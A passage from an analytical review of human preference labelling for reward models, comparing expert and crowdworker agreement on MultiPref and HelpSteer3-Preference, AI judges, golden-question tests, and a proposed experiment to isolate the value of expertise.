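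All these methods identify errors by comparing raters with one another, because the right answers are unknown. Hosseini and colleagues use a method that allows β to be negative, so that it can learn from someone who consistently picks the worse response. But if every score and every β changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the labels alone can't show whether most raters are right or most are wrong. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method chose the correct set of signs about 99% of the time.

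Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds each rater's true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. A model trained on labels with a shared bias won't meet that condition. In the example with 20% misleading pairs, the consensus is wrong on those pairs, so a rater who is always right agrees with it only 80% of the time, compared with 84% for an ordinary rater. A method that scores raters by their agreement with the consensus would therefore score her below an ordinary rater.

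A rater with unusual tastes would count for less in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts, so discounting raters can affect results. MultiPref's raters often disagreed strongly about which response was better, and RE-PO gave some of them noticeably less weight. Those raters may have been careless, or may have wanted different things from a chatbot than the others did.

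## Whether expert raters improve labels and reward models

Developers who can't tell from the labels which raters to trust could hire people who know the subject. Experts might spot errors that other raters miss, but many disagreements about chatbot answers are about other things, such as length, which subject knowledge doesn't settle. Of the disagreements in MultiPref that Zhang and colleagues examined, errors in a response played a part in 14% and length in 38%.

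### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref allows a direct comparison because each pair of responses has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from subject experts who had passed a screening (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*). Jha sorted the labels into first response better, second response better, or tie, and found that two experts gave the same pair different labels 50.1% of the time.

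Jha doesn't report how often two crowdworkers agreed, but the rate was probably below 55%. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of pairs, and both groups were unanimous on 27.6%, so the crowdworkers agreed with each other on 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed. They presumably agreed less often on the pairs that split the experts.

The lower limit comes from an analysis in which Jha counted a split group as a tie. The groups' verdicts then differed on 41.2% of pairs. Pairs on which both groups were unanimous for different verdicts account for 6.5 points of this, and pairs on which only the experts were unanimous account for at most 22.3 points. That leaves at least 12.4% of pairs on which only the crowdworkers were unanimous. Including the pairs on which both groups were unanimous, the crowdworkers agreed with one another on at least 40% of all pairs.

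Two experts therefore agreed on about 50% of pairs and two crowdworkers on between 40% and 55%, so the experts may have agreed up to ten points more often, or slightly less often.

Jha also compared the experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts on the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous. The verdicts differed on 23.6% of these pairs, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Slips could produce a similar rate of opposite winners even if everyone had the same preferences. Suppose four people have identical preferences and each independently picks the wrong response 20% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from ten people who repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers. Any two of them will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. If they form two groups of two, both groups will be unanimous for the same winner on 41% of pairs and for opposite winners on 5%. The groups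 would therefore choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

Anyone with the dataset could check this by regrouping the raters so each group has one expert and one crowdworker. If these mixed groups also chose opposite winners on about 9% of pairs, expertise would explain none of the 9.2%.

The experts and crowdworkers probably favoured slightly different models. Jha ranked the dataset's six language models by win rate, first with the experts' labels and then with the crowdworkers'. The order was the same, but win rates shifted by up to 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point if the groups had the same preferences. Jha estimates that switching from one group's labels to the other's would reorder a six-model ranking 28% of the time, and a ten-model ranking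 covering the same range of win rates 86% of the time.

None of this shows whether the experts or the crowdworkers were right. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained several reward models on MultiPref but did not compare the two groups' labels.

### Agreement with an AI judge

Another way to compare groups of raters is to see which one agrees more with a strong language model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. The experts were highly educated staff with several rounds of labelling training, and the other group were outside raters hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a tie.

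The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

The company then had an AI system based mainly on GPT-4 judge 85 examples. Its verdicts matched the trained staff's on 64% of them and the outside raters' on 44%. The company had focused on examples where the two groups disagreed, so these percentages don't show how often the system would match either group on ordinary pairs.

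The gap of 20 points shows that GPT-4 agreed with the staff more often than with the outside raters. The other percentages that Yan and colleagues report imply that it agreed with only the staff on 17 to 25 examples, and with only the outside raters on at most 8. But the staff had more education and training than the outside raters, and a different employer, so we can't tell from this test which of these differences mattered.

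Yan and colleagues also compare the 70% with the 64% and conclude that human raters match experts better than AI does. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the outside raters' 70% comes from all 209 pairs, and those raters would presumably have matched the staff less often on examples selected for disagreement.

Even a fair comparison with GPT-4 would not show which group gave better labels. The staff and GPT-4 could both favour long or neatly formatted answers, for example. AI judges can also be poor at recognising correct answers. JudgeBench is a difficult test in which each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, chose the correct one only 59.8% of the time, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

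The result also depends on the judge and the dataset. Jha had three newer models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers:

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The experts agreed more with the model in the Baichuan test, and the crowdworkers agreed more in this one, but agreement with a model does not prove quality. Jha suggests that companies may have trained these judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this without knowing what data the companies used.

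The judges are a poor standard for measuring people because their verdicts are unstable. Across all pairs, the judges chose the opposite response 24% to 45% of the time when Jha swapped the two responses. The table includes only pairs on which the judge's verdict stayed the same after the swap. Changing only one judge's required answer format also altered more than half of its verdicts.

### Disagreement among specialists

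Jha made a similar comparison using MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots. Its creators had judged some of the same responses as a group of recruited experts. On the 246 comparisons where neither group was split, the two groups' verdicts differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners in 8.5% of cases. Two groups with relevant knowledge contradicted each other about as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did.

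HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't show higher agreement among specialists either. Wang and colleagues report a kappa after filtering of 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, although the science and code raters had to meet stricter requirements. The filtering could hide a difference between the groups.

Specialists may also need guidance on what to look for. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on questions about images, used expert raters, paid $250 an hour, for mathematics, general topics and 30 academic subjects. These raters had trouble agreeing, but they agreed more when told to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Without that instruction, two specialists could notice the same small mistake and disagree about whether it should decide the comparison.

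### Reward models trained on specialists' labels

If experts give better labels, those labels should produce better reward models. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which both pair a correct response with an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the incorrect response is a good response with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word.

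Two different reward models achieved the best scores, one with 82.4% on RM-Bench and the other with 73.7% on JudgeBench. The previously reported records were 70.1% and 64.3%. The model with the best RM-Bench score was trained only on comparisons in languages other than English, for which raters had to be fluent but did not need a degree. The model with the best JudgeBench score was trained on the general, science and code comparisons together.

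Wang and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data, and it scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. More than half of the gain on RM-Bench and nearly half of the gain on JudgeBench therefore came without the new specialist labels.

They also trained a reward model on each part of the dataset:

| Training data | Entry requirement for raters | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
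|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Lowest | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Work in software engineering | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | Fluency | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | Mixed | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | Mixed | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The science and general labels produced reward models of about the same quality. The JudgeBench percentages fit a test of 350 pairs, which would mean the general model got 244 right and the science model 241. The science model did no better even in subjects where a science degree should help. On mathematics questions, it scored about the same as the general model on RM-Bench (79.9% and 79.8%) and lower on JudgeBench (75.0% and 82.1%).

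The science model was trained on only about a quarter as many comparisons as the general model, so each expert label may have helped more. But the amount of data may not have mattered much, since HelpSteer2-Preference is half the size of the general set and produced about the same scores. Wang and colleagues could test this by retraining on only 4,918 comparisons from the general set.

When the science comparisons were left out of the full dataset, the RM-Bench score fell from 78.5% to 77.1%, while the JudgeBench score rose from 68.9% to 70.3%.

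The code results show that training a reward model on expert labels can make it favour appearance. In RM-Bench, a pair is easy if the correct response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and hard if the incorrect one is. The reward model trained on software engineers' labels scored 94.0% on easy pairs and 52.2% on hard ones, barely better than guessing. The general model scored 90.4% and 67.5%.

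The software engineers may have been following their instructions well rather than being fooled. Wang and colleagues had told them to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a good style, which matters in real software but not on a benchmark that only checks correctness.

The problem extended beyond code. The model trained on general, science and code comparisons together preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Selecting raters by their degrees and work experience for part of the data did not prevent a strong preference for length.

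The differences in the table also don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the prompts, the length of the responses and the number of comparisons varied between the parts of the dataset. The code raters had extra instructions, and a different vendor supplied the raters for other languages. Comparing the whole dataset with HelpSteer2-Preference has the same problem, because the NVIDIA team also collected new prompts and responses and more than four times as many comparisons.

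Other changes have since raised the scores further. Wang and colleagues used the same human labels to train reward models that write a critique before giving a score. These models reached 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench when the team averaged 32 scores for each response. Liu and colleagues reached 96.0% and 83.4% with a much smaller model, trained on tens of millions of pairs. AI systems labelled or filtered most of those pairs, and people checked a small share. A reward model can therefore do well on these benchmarks without an expert judging every pair.

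### The same raters with better information

Liu and colleagues also tested how raters' working conditions affect their labels. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. The same raters then labelled three sets of comparisons, each under different conditions, and the researchers added each set to the training data in turn.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
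|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, the qualities a good response should have, and how to judge that particular pair. Under the full procedure, raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves.

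The three sets contained different pairs, so some of the differences in results could come from the pairs themselves. Liu and colleagues made the sets similar in topic and in how hard the pairs were to judge, and checked beforehand that the sets produced reward models within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than that margin and could be zero, but the 2.8-point gap between the first and last conditions is much larger.

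The gain seems more likely to have come from people and tools working well together than from raters copying their AI assistants' opinions. When language models filtered the data without human help, the average score rose by only 0.1 points, so copying would explain the gain only if the raters' assistants were much better than those models. However, a single experiment with no repeated runs can't establish that collaboration caused the gain.

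This is the best evidence here about what improves labels, because the raters stayed the same. A rater who thinks England won Euro 2024 can correct her mistake without a degree if she has to look up the result. But search may be less useful for an answer about an unusual chemical reaction, because a rater has to know which step is suspicious before she can check it. The experiment had no group of subject experts, so it can't show whether tools replace their knowledge or make it more useful.

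### One expert or several ordinary raters

Whether expert labels are worth their price also depends on how accurate several ordinary raters would be together. Suppose an ordinary rater chooses the correct response 80% of the time and an expert 90%. If three ordinary raters make their mistakes independently, all three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two will be right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Their majority vote will therefore be right 89.6% of the time, almost as often as one expert.

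*Multimodal RewardBench* paid experts $250 an hour, so a label costs about $42 if an expert spends ten minutes on each pair. Three ordinary raters working at the same speed would together cost less than the expert if each earned less than $83 an hour. At $25 an hour, nine would still cost less than one expert, and their majority would be right 98% of the time.

But shared errors can remove this advantage. Suppose 15% of pairs mislead every ordinary rater, perhaps because the wrong answer contains a convincing but false explanation. To be right on 80% of all pairs, each rater must be right on 94% of the others. A majority of three would then be right on only 84% of all pairs, and adding more ordinary raters could not raise this above 85%. If the developer needed 90% accuracy, an expert who reached it would be the better choice at almost any price.

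An expert is therefore most useful on pairs that mislead ordinary raters in the same way. A developer could look for such pairs by having experts check a sample of the ordinary raters' unanimous verdicts. Experts would miss these pairs if they checked only those on which ordinary raters disagree.

The calculation also depends on what the labels are for. A benchmark needs each label to be right, so one expert is worth three ordinary raters in this example. A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so some random errors cancel out. If a share e of the labels are wrong at random, it needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn as well as it would from error-free ones. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 1.6 times at 10%, so one expert label is worth only about 1.8 ordinary ones. A developer with three ordinary raters would usually learn more by giving each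 a different pair than by giving all three the same one.

However, repeated labels can also improve a reward model by showing how much raters agree. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores of the two responses in a MultiPref pair when more of the four raters agreed. It scored 3 points higher than a standard model on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several labels per pair (four here), so using fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean collecting fewer labels. The method makes most sense for developers who already collect several labels per pair.

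### Degrees and test questions

A rater's degree is easy to check before hiring, but it is a weak predictor of how carefully they will read two chatbot answers. Developers can measure this care by including some pairs in the work whose correct label they already know.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared two kinds of test question. Some were instructions such as "Please select the first option", which surveys often use to check attention. Others were realistic comparisons with a clear answer, which raters could not easily distinguish from the rest of their work. Among 90 raters on Prolific, the realistic comparisons were better at identifying which raters were accurate on the other comparisons. Someone who skims the responses will still notice a direct instruction, but may get a realistic comparison wrong.

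A short test doesn't reliably separate good raters from average ones. The table shows how often raters with a true accuracy of 90% or 80% would pass two tests.

| Pass mark | Raters who are right 90% of the time | Raters who are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 out of 20 | 87% pass | 41% pass |
| 86 out of 100 | 93% pass | 8% pass |

This is consistent with the researchers' advice to use between a few tens and a hundred questions. They also point out that a bonus for passing gives raters a reason to work only hard enough to pass, so many will end up close to the pass mark, where luck matters most. By their analysis, adding questions therefore reduces the role of luck much more slowly than it would if raters' effort were fixed.

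For their questions, Liu and colleagues chose the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets, human labels matched the model's choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. These questions work well for detecting inattention but are too easy to identify expertise. A careful person with no scientific training could pass, and an expert who noticed an error the reward model had missed might fail. The researchers suggest having human experts review the questions before using them.

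A test of expertise would need pairs in which the wrong answer looks better to a non-expert. The developer would have to pay specialists to write or verify these pairs, but could reuse them for many raters. The test would also identify people who know the subject without a degree in it, and people with a degree who have forgotten what they learned.

Developers can combine the two approaches. Wang and colleagues explain that raters for the original HelpSteer dataset had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before they could join. The Prolific experiment didn't compare degrees with test scores, so it can't show how much a degree would add once a rater has passed a good test.

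### An experiment that would isolate expertise

To measure the effect of expertise, a developer would have to change only who gives the labels. For example, two groups of raters, one with graduate degrees in chemistry and one without, could judge the same several thousand pairs of answers to chemistry questions, with the same instructions, time limits and tools. Within each group, the developer would assign raters to pairs at random, so that the most careful raters didn't all get the easiest pairs.

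The two sets of labels should also cost the same. If a chemist costs three times as much as an ordinary rater, the developer could buy one label per pair from a chemist for the first set and three per pair from ordinary raters for the second. She would then train the same reward model on each set several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

The result of comparing reward models also depends on the test. If another group of chemists chose the right answers by preference, the test could favour the reward model trained on chemists' preferences. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with the original RewardBench, which used GPT-4 to decide some of the right answers and so favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. A better test would use questions that a calculation or published measurement can settle, and would include many pairs in which the wrong answer is longer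 or more confident.

The test must also be large enough to detect a small advantage for the experts. If the two reward models disagreed on 15% of test pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2 points on a test of 350 pairs, which appears to be the size of JudgeBench, and 1 point on a test of 1,500 pairs. The smaller test could easily miss an advantage of one or two points.

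Giving search and AI tools to a random half of each group would show whether the tools help chemists and non-chemists equally. If the difference between the groups disappeared when both had tools, the developer could save money by not hiring chemists. If the difference grew, the chemists would be using their knowledge to decide what to check.

A developer could use the experiment to find out whether hiring chemists produces a better reward model for the same money. The experiment could not show that a chemistry degree causes better judgment, because people who earn one may differ in other ways.

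Researchers could run a cheaper version with existing data by training one reward model on the MultiPref experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. The two sets would have the same number of labels but differ in cost. Kaufmann and colleagues have already trained reward models on this dataset with 30 different random splits, so most of the method exists.
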